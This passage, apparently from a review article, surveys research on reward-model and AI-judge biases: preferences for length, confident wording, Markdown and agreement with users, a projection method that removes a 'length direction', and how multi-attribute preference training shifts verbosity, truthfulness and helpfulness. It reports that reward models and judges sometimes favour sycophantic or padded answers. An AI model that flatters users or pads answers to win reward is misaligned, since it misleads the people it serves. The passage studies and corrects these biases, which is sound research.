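Comparing answers to the same prompt is more informative. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 ordinary answers to each GSM8K question, the average correlation between length and score was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models. Natural differences in length barely affected their scores, so the penalty may appear mainly when an answer is much longer than usual. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, three of the four gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.13, while the AllenAI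 model slightly favoured shorter ones. The same reward model can therefore favour longer answers on one kind of prompt and shorter answers on another.

### Removing the length direction

To correct a reward model, Fein and colleagues first record its internal representation at the end of each answer, just before the final layer turns it into a score. They average these representations over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The resulting vector, p, is the length direction. For a new answer with representation h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

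h′ = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, suppose p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then p · h is 2, and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The final layer scores h′ instead of h. The method requires no retraining and works whether the model rewards or penalises length. Subtracting points for each extra word would have improved DeBERTa but made the other four models worse.

After the correction, the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions almost vanished for DeBERTa and fell to about three points for the two Qwen-based models. The AllenAI model's gap shrank from 25 points to 6. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only two points on verbose solutions, which could be chance. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped to about 46% in both conditions because, without its preference for length, it had no other basis for ranking solutions.

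A linear classifier could initially separate verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly in the four newer models. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction, it did little better than guessing in the AllenAI model but still did fairly well in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The Skywork model seems to represent length in several ways, so some information about length remains after that direction is removed.

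The correction helped less with selecting ordinary answers. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when choosing the best of 64 GSM8K solutions, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to AlpacaEval prompts. On a win rate adjusted for length, the corrected choices beat the original ones for four models but lost for the AllenAI model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with losses of about two points each for DeBERTa and the AllenAI model. The correction takes little compute, but a developer would need to test it on each reward model and each kind of prompt.

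### Confidence, agreement and familiar writing

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models for other preferences. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points. The models also generally preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Removing an "uncertainty direction" cut the average loss of accuracy to roughly zero.

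Agreement with the user was harder to correct. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing an "agreement direction" often suppressed useful agreement too. After the correction, the AllenAI model accepted the user's wrong suggestion on multiple-choice mathematics questions 89% of the time, up from 76%. When the user was right and the model was wrong, it accepted the user's answer 28% of the time, down from 96%.

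Scores also depended on the order of options in the prompt. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first over the last. Scores also varied with which language model an answer resembled. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but one reached 0.37. Datasets like HelpSteer2 don't rate most of these qualities separately, so a developer who checks only the rated attributes would miss them.

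*Reward Auditor* (2025) found that 21 of 26 reward models failed both tests with altered prompts and tests with restyled answers. Restyling the answers caused more and larger failures than altering the prompts.

### Asking people about the same changes

People may like numbered lists, so a reward model that scores an answer higher for having one isn't necessarily wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares human and model judgements of the same pairs of answers. It studies five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

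They made the pairs with the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, in which one rewrite adds the feature and the next removes it. One of their examples starts with the claim that exercise is good for blood pressure and weight, and the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. All four reward models were trained on Skywork's preference collection.

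Bharadwaj and colleagues report both how often a model preferred the answer with the feature and how often its choice differed from the human majority. A model can choose that answer as often as people do and still disagree with them on many pairs. If people and a model each choose the wordier answer in 60 of 100 pairs, they may disagree on as few as 0 pairs or as many as 80.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, and was lowest for structure, at around 15%. The models chose the structured answer, which used lists, in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The models' preference for wordier answers was weaker, at 60.1%, but it matched people's choices less well.

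The general-purpose models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favoured sycophantic answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People favoured them in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models did so less often than people.

The length pairs probably differ in more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the short answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a daily duration and the hormone cortisol. Raters may prefer it for the extra facts or reject it for the technical language.

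### Looking for the cause in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The models may therefore have learned their preference for lists directly from the labels, and people also preferred lists in the controlled pairs. The imbalance for jargon looks too small to explain the models' preference for it, unless training amplified the imbalance.

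In the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that models turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. The comparison suggests this but can't show that these particular patterns were the cause, since jargon, for example, may accompany other qualities that raters liked.

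They then tried to change the models' preferences with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the preference labels unchanged. After training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
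|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method worked best for the features on which models and people had disagreed most. It made results slightly worse for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did. This is unsurprising because every new pair puts the feature in the losing answer, so the model learns that the feature is bad, even where people like it or don't care. A more natural way to teach indifference would be to put the feature in better and worse answers equally often.

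### Separating padding from completeness in AI judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges to compare answers, and when they rely on the verdicts they can also take on the judges' preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether such judges favour padding or completeness. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded a short answer without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

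The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to 1. Soumik also compared answers that used Markdown headings, bullets and bold text with the same content in plain prose, and scored these pairs the same way.

| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, detailed prompt | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt | Markdown score |
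|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but with a simple prompt only three clearly favoured padding. A judge that scored answers only on length would choose the longer one in both tests. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with rewarding completeness but not filler.

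Neither of those two results differs reliably from zero, because with 50 pairs a score near zero has a standard error of up to 0.14. Both judges also moved towards longer answers when Soumik presented each pair in both orders and used a more detailed prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria. A tendency to favour padding therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs but scored them by actual length.

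Formatting had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. Two people who judged 30 of the Markdown pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Soumik was one of the two people, so a larger study would better show what readers want.

Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them on the MT-Bench benchmark. It concludes that judges have become substantially less sensitive to verbosity over two generations of models, but limits this result to one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length differences. Its scores aren't comparable with Soumik's, which come from pairs built to isolate padding.

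### Testing a reward model with rewritten pairs

Anyone with access to a reward model can run this kind of test by applying the double rewrite to a few hundred answers to varied prompts. They can then record the average difference in score between the two versions and how often the version with more of the attribute scores higher.

When testing whether a reward model favours length, it helps to start with both long and short answers. Reber and colleagues distinguish an attribute's effect on answers that already have it from its effect on answers that lack it, and the two can differ substantially. For example, trimming a rambling answer might not change its reward, while padding a concise one might lower it.

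Length needs several kinds of rewrite:

- **Filler.** Repeat points or add empty phrases. A higher score suggests verbosity bias.
- **Detail.** Add relevant facts. A higher score may be justified.
- **Omission.** Cut necessary content from a complete answer. The score should fall.

For questions with a known answer, lengthening the wrong answers as well as the right ones would fill the gap in the GSM8K test. It would show whether a reward model penalises all long answers or has particular trouble with long correct ones.

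The main weakness is that the rewriter may change the tone, vocabulary or facts along with the attribute, as in the example about exercise, and the second rewrite doesn't always cancel these side effects. Both rewrites also have the style of the model that wrote them, which may differ from the style of the answers that the reward model will score in use. Some attributes are almost impossible to change alone. For example, making a correct answer incorrect usually makes it less helpful too.

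An average can also hide effects that differ between prompts. If extra length raises scores on essay questions and lowers them on yes-or-no questions, the two effects may cancel out. The test can reveal a reward model's preference, but finding out whether people share it requires human judgments of the same pairs.

### Testing a reward model with matched ratings

The other approach uses answers that people have already rated. From a dataset such as HelpSteer2, one can select pairs of answers to the same prompt whose ratings differ by at least 2 on one attribute and by at most 1 on each of the others, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer rated higher on that attribute. These thresholds are examples, and stricter ones would isolate the attribute better but leave fewer pairs.

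The two answers about religious comments in Nvidia's guidelines qualify as a verbosity pair because their verbosity ratings are 0 and 2 and no other ratings differ by more than 1. But the shorter answer, "No", is also rated one point more helpful. Even in a matched pair like this, a reward model that prefers the shorter answer may be responding to helpfulness or to brevity. Choosing pairs so that the differences in helpfulness average out to zero would reduce this problem.

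Matched pairs have the advantage that nobody has rewritten them to fit the test, but they control only for attributes that someone has rated. If wordy answers in the dataset also tend to use lists, any effect of the lists will look like an effect of verbosity. A rewrite can avoid this by keeping the formatting fixed.

Rating errors are another difficulty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator at 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness, but only 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. At 0.26, a two-point difference in one annotator's coherence ratings would reflect a real difference of only about half a point on average. Averaging several annotators' ratings reduces the error, but selecting pairs for their large rated differences also selects large errors. If a reward model doesn't respond to such a difference,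 the reason may be that the real difference is small. Errors can also hide real differences on the attributes that are supposed to match.

Some attributes provide few pairs. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings are so closely correlated that two answers rarely differ a lot on one and only a little on the other. Complexity provides few pairs because two answers to the same prompt tend to have similar complexity ratings, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.02 for verbosity. If ratings are roughly normal and rounded to whole numbers, these correlations and the spread of ratings that Wang and colleagues published imply that about 16% of pairs should differ by at least 2 on verbosity, but only about 1% on complexity.

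The pairs should also be new to the reward model. Many reward models have been trained on HelpSteer2, directly or through collections such as Skywork's, and could have learned the preferred answers in its training split. The validation split has only about 530 pairs. By the same estimate, that leaves around 85 for verbosity and five or six for complexity, before discarding those that differ too much on another attribute.

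## What happens to the other attributes when a language model is trained on one?

Training a language model for helpfulness usually makes its answers more correct and coherent too. On HelpSteer it also made them wordier, while on HelpSteer2 the effect on length varied with the training method. In some experiments, it made answers less truthful. Training on verbosity alone left coherence almost unchanged.

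### Training on helpfulness and a second attribute

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (September 2026), Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on helpfulness and one other attribute. They wanted to know whether a simple count made before training could predict which attributes would improve together.

That count is the conflict rate, the share of pairs in which the two attributes favour different answers. Tsoi and Dönmez leave out pairs that tie on either attribute. In Nvidia's example about religious comments, "No" scores higher on helpfulness and the full sentence scores higher on verbosity, so the pair conflicts. The same pair is excluded from the rate for helpfulness and correctness because the two answers tie on correctness.

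Tsoi and Dönmez first fine-tuned a reference model on the more helpful answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the second attribute. They then trained the policy with a variant of DPO called MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization). Its loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( [β·d − (1 − w)·m] / w )

Here d is the policy's gain in log-probability for the more helpful answer minus its gain for the less helpful one, which is the quantity ordinary DPO increases. The margin m is the second attribute's reward for the more helpful answer minus its reward for the less helpful one. The weight w sets the importance of helpfulness. When w = 1, the margin drops out, leaving ordinary DPO on helpfulness.

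Pairs on which the two attributes agree have the most influence on the policy. For example, when w is 0.5 and training has just begun, so d is 0, the loss is 1.31 if the more helpful answer also scores one point higher on the second attribute. If that answer scores one point lower, the loss is 0.31, and the pair affects the policy only about a third as strongly.

Each trained policy answered 400 new prompts, and ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, scored the answers. The last column counts the weights at which both attributes improved on the reference model.

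| Dataset | Second attribute | Conflict rate with helpfulness | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 2.7% | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 6.7% | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | More verbosity | 22.6% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer | Less verbosity (concision) | 77.4% | 0 of 6 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0 of 5 |
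| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 18.1% | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0 of 5 |

The HelpSteer results closely follow the conflict rate. With correctness as the second attribute and a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and the correctness score from 0.636 to 0.706. Complexity, a borderline case, rose at every weight, and so did average helpfulness, at least slightly. The count of two therefore presumably excludes gains small enough to be due to chance.

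### More helpful answers were usually wordier

The 77.4% conflict rate for concision means that the more helpful answer was also the more verbose one in that share of the pairs with a winner on both attributes. HelpSteer's correlation of 0.26 between helpfulness and verbosity ratings suggests a weaker link. HelpSteer's answers averaged only 497 characters, so the more verbose ones may often have been the only complete ones.

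The concision runs show how strongly helpfulness pulls a policy towards wordiness, because the training objective pushed the other way. These figures come from a second round of generation in which Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed repetition:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness score | Verbosity score | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.386 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.274 | 33 |
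| 0.2 | 0.547 | 0.284 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 0.592 | 0.330 | 52 |
| 0.6 | 0.645 | 0.426 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 0.668 | 0.505 | 141 |
| 0.9 | 0.674 | 0.522 | 154 |

With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, answers were 75% longer than the reference model's, even though the objective still partly rewarded brevity. Answers stayed shorter than the reference model's only when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or less. That threshold applies only to this experiment, because the two rewards have different scales and the weights don't measure how much each one influenced training. Still, answers clearly got longer with more weight on helpfulness, and this result comes from word counts, so it doesn't depend on ArmoRM.

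### Why UltraFeedback looked different

UltraFeedback's conflict rates are all a little lower than the rate for complexity, yet the second attribute got worse at every weight. The policies got stuck repeating text. Their answers averaged up to 972 words, compared with 234 for the reference model, and in the worst case 97% of answers repeated some four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez had the models pick the most probable next token every time, which often produces repetitive text.

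They generated all the answers again with a penalty for repeated tokens and a ban on repeating any sequence of four. The UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter on average, and their scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The reference model's answers went through the same change, so the comparison is fair:

| Second attribute | Helpfulness, reference | Helpfulness, trained policies | Second attribute, reference | Second attribute, trained policies |
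|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.442 | 0.544 to 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.548 to 0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.442 | 0.546 to 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.536 to 0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.442 | 0.543 to 0.553 | 0.595 | 0.543 to 0.574 |

Honesty and instruction-following now improved with helpfulness at every weight, as their conflict rates would suggest. Truthfulness still fell at every weight, and fell most at the highest weight on helpfulness. Its conflict rate is only one point above honesty's, so the conflict rate doesn't explain the difference. Answers grew from 270 to 347 words as the weight on helpfulness rose, and a longer answer has more room for false claims. But ArmoRM may also score long answers as less truthful even when they contain nothing false.

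For HelpSteer, suppressing repetition changed average scores by less than 0.04, but this was enough to resolve the borderline cases, so that complexity and verbosity now rose with helpfulness at every weight.

Tsoi and Dönmez can't say whether the UltraFeedback answers really improved or ArmoRM just penalizes repetition, because ArmoRM was their only scorer and its training data included ratings from both datasets. They also used one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset and trained each policy once, so some differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance. The amount of data also mattered. When they kept only pairs that fit within 512 tokens, about a third of HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness both ended slightly below the reference model's at weights of 0.6 and above.

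No policy in these runs trained on helpfulness alone, because the weight on helpfulness went no higher than 0.8 or 0.9. The reference model had already learned from the more helpful answers, so any wordiness it gained at that stage is part of the starting point for the comparison.

### Changing the conflict rate directly

Seven attribute pairs differ in many ways besides their conflict rates, so comparing them tests the effect of conflict only indirectly. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers varied the share of response pairs in the training data on which two attributes conflicted. They used DPO to train a separate model on each attribute, then blended the models' weights. As conflicts became more common, scores on both attributes fell. When 90% of response pairs conflicted, the blended models did hardly better than the model before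 preference training. The loss was smaller for correctness and verbosity than for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Tsoi and Dönmez ran a similar experiment with UltraFeedback's instruction-following ratings. They trained the instruction-following reward model on only the conflicting pairs or only the non-conflicting pairs, and left the helpfulness pairs unchanged. With conflicting pairs and a weight of 0.1, instruction-following held steady and helpfulness fell from 0.432 to 0.412. With non-conflicting pairs, helpfulness rose to 0.451 and instruction-following fell from 0.509 to 0.475. But answers averaged 212 words from the conflicting-pairs policy and 676 from the other, so length may account for much of the difference.

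### Training on exactly one attribute

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one attribute and then on another. They wanted to see how much the second stage would undo the first, but the first stage also tests training on a single attribute.

For HelpSteer2, Bhandari and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt whose ratings differed by at least one point, which gave 2,229 training pairs for verbosity and 1,878 for coherence. They evaluated the models on held-out pairs, without generating new answers, by checking whether training had shifted the model's probabilities towards the preferred answer, compared with the original model. If a model had learned nothing about an attribute, this shift should appear in about half the pairs.

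| Dataset | Trained on | Result for that attribute | Other attribute | Result for other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | Coherence | 51.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | Verbosity | 45.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 85.1% | Honesty | 84.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | Instruction-following | 85.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | Harmlessness | 73.5% |
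| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | Helpfulness | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | Harmlessness | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | Helpfulness | 38.1% |

Training on verbosity did not change coherence. Training on coherence moved the model slightly towards the less verbose answers, which makes sense because repetition lowers an answer's coherence score under Nvidia's guidelines. But with 527 test pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so 45.3% is only just distinguishable from 50%.

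On UltraFeedback, training a model on either honesty or instruction-following taught it almost as much about the other attribute, and training on honesty taught it more about instruction-following than about honesty. This fits the strong correlations among GPT-4's ratings. A developer would find it hard to train a model on one of these two attributes without also teaching it the other.

Training on helpfulness made harmlessness worse on one safety dataset and better on another. In HH-RLHF, the two attributes come from different sets of prompts, and training on either one hurt the other. In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training improved harmlessness more than it improved helpfulness. Bhandari and colleagues note that the helpful answers they used were mostly benign.

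Results can differ even on the same dataset. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, at weights from 0 to 1, and the model trained on helpfulness alone gave the most harmful answers of the series. Their starting model was Alpaca-7B, which had much less safety training than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they scored answers the models wrote instead of the probabilities assigned to existing answers. Either difference could matter. A model can shift its probabilities towards the safer of two given answers and still write unsafe answers itself.

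### The order of training

After the second stage on HelpSteer2, Bhandari and colleagues tested both attributes again:

| Order | Verbosity, after first and second stage | Coherence, after first and second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1%, 80.1% | 51.2%, 59.8% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 45.3%, 83.9% | 66.0%, 57.0% |

In each case, the second stage weakened what the model had learned in the first, by 6 points for verbosity and 9 for coherence. The order made little difference to the final results, and verbosity ended far ahead of coherence either way. Verbosity is probably easier to learn, and HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more about it than about coherence, so the verbosity pairs contain fewer wrong labels.

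Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the two attributes directly conflict by comparing the parameter changes each one called for during the second stage. The directions were almost exactly perpendicular on all four datasets, including HH-RLHF, where the attributes clearly interfered. They conclude that direct opposition probably isn't the main cause of the interference. This evidence is weak because two unrelated directions among 84 million trainable parameters would be nearly perpendicular anyway, and a small overlap might be enough to change behaviour.

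### Leaving out one label at a time

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried the reverse with the original HelpSteer, removing one attribute at a time. They trained Llama 2 70B with SteerLM, which puts attribute labels in the model's input, and then asked for a score of 4 on every HelpSteer attribute. All versions learned from the same conversations from the Open Assistant dataset, so only the labels differed.

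TruthfulQA was the measure of correctness. It has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, and the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true options. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, was the proxy for helpfulness.

| Labels in training | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.561 | 7.54 | 1,193 |
| Without helpfulness | 0.575 | 7.17 | 1,086 |
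| Without correctness | 0.547 | 6.92 | 1,175 |
| Without coherence | 0.538 | 7.13 | 1,170 |
| Without complexity | 0.537 | 7.12 | 1,143 |
| Without verbosity | 0.522 | 7.07 | 1,022 |
| Without any HelpSteer label | 0.539 | 6.90 | 825 |

TruthfulQA scores rose when Wang and colleagues removed the helpfulness label, so they inferred that training for helpfulness alone, as most developers did, might leave a model less correct than it could be. They didn't test this, which would have required training a model on helpfulness with the other four labels removed.

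The version without helpfulness still had a very similar label, "quality". This was one of four Open Assistant labels that Wang and colleagues used alongside HelpSteer's attributes, and they describe it as the closest match to their own definition of helpfulness. The rise of 0.014 is also small. With 817 questions, the standard error of a single score could be as high as 0.017, although the difference between the models is more reliable than that because both were tested on the same questions.

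The other rows make the inference look even weaker. Removing the correctness label lowered TruthfulQA by 0.014, but removing the verbosity label lowered it by 0.040. If a change in TruthfulQA showed how much a label contributes to correctness, the verbosity label would contribute more than the correctness label. The verbosity label may let the model treat wordiness separately, so that without it a request for high correctness becomes partly a request for length. Or the differences may be mostly noise from single training runs.

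The last column, average answer length, is more informative about what the labels pick up from other attributes. Answers averaged 825 characters with only the Open Assistant labels. Adding all of HelpSteer's labels except verbosity raised the average to 1,022, and adding verbosity raised it to 1,193. More than half of the increase therefore came before the verbosity labels were added.

### Truthfulness in the HelpSteer2 models

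For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a policy on helpfulness alone, using DPO on pairs built from the helpfulness ratings. They compared it with policies trained on a weighted score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, except the iterative run, which continued from the DPO model.

| Training | Target | TruthfulQA | Average characters on MT-Bench |
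|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 0.603 | 1,514 |
| DPO | Helpfulness | 0.632 | 1,532 |
| Iterative DPO | Weighted score | 0.633 | 1,492 |
| PPO | Weighted score | 0.563 | 1,497 |

Training on helpfulness improved truthfulness, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because of the 2023 ablation. They attribute the gain to the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness, since pairs chosen for helpfulness mostly also separate right answers from wrong ones. Length hardly changed, which is consistent with the correlation of only 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness.

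PPO lowered the model's TruthfulQA score even though correctness had the largest weight in its reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the policy got worse at them. The prompts can't be the whole cause, because DPO used the same HelpSteer2 prompts and its score rose. The weighted reward score can't be the whole cause either, because iterative DPO used it without a drop in TruthfulQA. That leaves something about PPO itself or its combination with these prompts. The PPO model's written answers may also have been as accurate as before, since this form of TruthfulQA only compares the probabilities of ready-made options.

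### Length in the 2024 reinforcement learning run

Later in 2024, for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used a stronger reward model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings and then overall preferences. The table includes a score from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. This version of the score adjusts statistically for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers.

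| Training | Learned from | Average characters on MT-Bench | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 1,729 | 38.1% |
| DPO | Helpfulness pairs | 1,609 | 32.6% |
| DPO | Overall preferences | 1,502 | 40.4% |
| PPO | Older five-attribute reward model | 1,506 | 38.2% |
| PPO | Newer reward model | 1,843 | 43.8% |
| REINFORCE | Newer reward model | 2,200 | 57.6% |

REINFORCE made answers 27% longer. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text is useful, because the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by almost 20 points. That rise makes pure padding unlikely, but the adjustment removes only the average effect of length on the judge's choices. It can't show whether the added text is true, and other features of the new style may also have raised the score. The length and the score were also measured on different prompts, so the table doesn't show how much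 longer the AlpacaEval answers became.

One of their examples shows how length and correctness can rise together. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the DPO and PPO models replied in one short sentence that there were two. The REINFORCE model spelled out the word in a numbered list and correctly counted three. The longer answer was better here because writing out the letters helped the model count them.

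The model's general ability changed little. Its accuracy went from 82.2% to 82.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 91.6% to 90.9% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and from 80.5% to 83.5% on the HumanEval programming tasks. The model became more helpful and its responses became longer, but it gained little knowledge or mathematical skill.

Helpfulness training made the same starting model's answers shorter in three of these runs and longer in two. The reward model seems to matter, since PPO produced much longer answers with the newer one, although that run also had a second round of training. How strongly the algorithm optimizes the reward probably matters too. REINFORCE reached higher rewards than PPO with the same reward model, and its answers were longer.

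### Predicting which attributes come along

When a model is trained on helpfulness, correctness is the attribute that improves most reliably. It improved on HelpSteer at every weight and on HelpSteer2 under DPO, and the same answer almost always rates higher on both attributes. Coherence also improved on HelpSteer, where its ratings conflicted with helpfulness nearly as rarely. Verbosity and complexity rose on HelpSteer too, but its answers were short, and the HelpSteer2 runs suggest that training on helpfulness does not in itself keep lengthening answers that are already longer.

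Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a rule for reinforcement learning that is the selection formula applied to one small update. An attribute rises if its covariance with the trained score is positive and falls if it is negative. The covariance is measured among the policy's current answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so it changes as those answers change during training.

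Suppose a model answers a question either thoroughly, rated 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, or tersely, rated 3 and 1. If each kind of answer appears half the time, the covariance between the two ratings is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, and training on helpfulness will make the model wordier. Once 99% of its answers are thorough, the covariance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 × 2, or about 0.02, and verbosity has almost stopped rising. Training on one attribute can therefore raise another a lot in a weak model but very little in a model whose answers already rate highly on it.

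The rule can lead to different outcomes in different models. Lu and Jiang trained small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared nine existing ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and with the ninth the model failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, seven of the nine improved all three. Which attributes improve together therefore depends partly on the model, and results from Llama 2 in particular may not carry over to newer models.

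For DPO, the size of the differences matters as well as how often they conflict with the preferences. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, add up the length that preferred answers save when they are shorter and divide it by the total length they add when they are longer. They predict that answers will grow if this ratio is below 1. The preferred answer is longer in 57% of their HelpSteer2 pairs. If the average length difference were the same in the 43% where it is shorter, the ratio would be 0.43 / 0.57, or 0.75. If the average difference were 1.5 times as large in that 43%, the ratio would be 1.13, and answers shouldn't grow even though most preferred answers are longer.

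Liu and Yan gave HelpSteer2 a value below 1 and found that answers did get longer. Nvidia's two DPO runs on helpfulness pairs don't fit this well, since one lengthened answers by about 1% and the other shortened them by 7%. The prediction assumes small updates and doesn't account for the length of the policy's own answers before training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers already averaged 1,729 characters, compared with 1,493 for the HelpSteer2 answers, so training on those shorter answers may have shortened its own.

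## Can one attribute be steered without moving the others?

To some extent, one attribute can be steered without changing the others, at least when that attribute is verbosity. In one 2026 experiment, steering made a model's answers slightly more concise without making them less helpful or coherent. The evidence for other attributes is weaker, mostly because researchers who steered one attribute often didn't measure the rest.

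Training on helpfulness often changes several attributes at once, but that doesn't prove they are entangled. A model may write longer answers because longer ones earned higher rewards, and still be able to write short, helpful ones on request. Steering tests for entanglement directly by changing the requested level of one attribute, keeping the requested levels of the others the same, and measuring all of them in the new answers.

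### Measuring what else moved

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, score this test with two numbers. They treat a text as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the requested distance. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the movement perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the total distance moved.

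Suppose a user asks a model to raise a text's reading difficulty by 0.3 and keep its length the same, but the model raises difficulty by 0.2 and length by 0.15. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. The text moved a total distance of 0.25, so orthogonality is 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6. A benchmark that measured only reading difficulty would miss the change in length.

Chang and colleagues had models rewrite each of 64 texts towards 32 targets. They used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and word count. They sampled targets evenly, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones such as "more formal and longer". The best Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.72, which means a typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested direction as along it.

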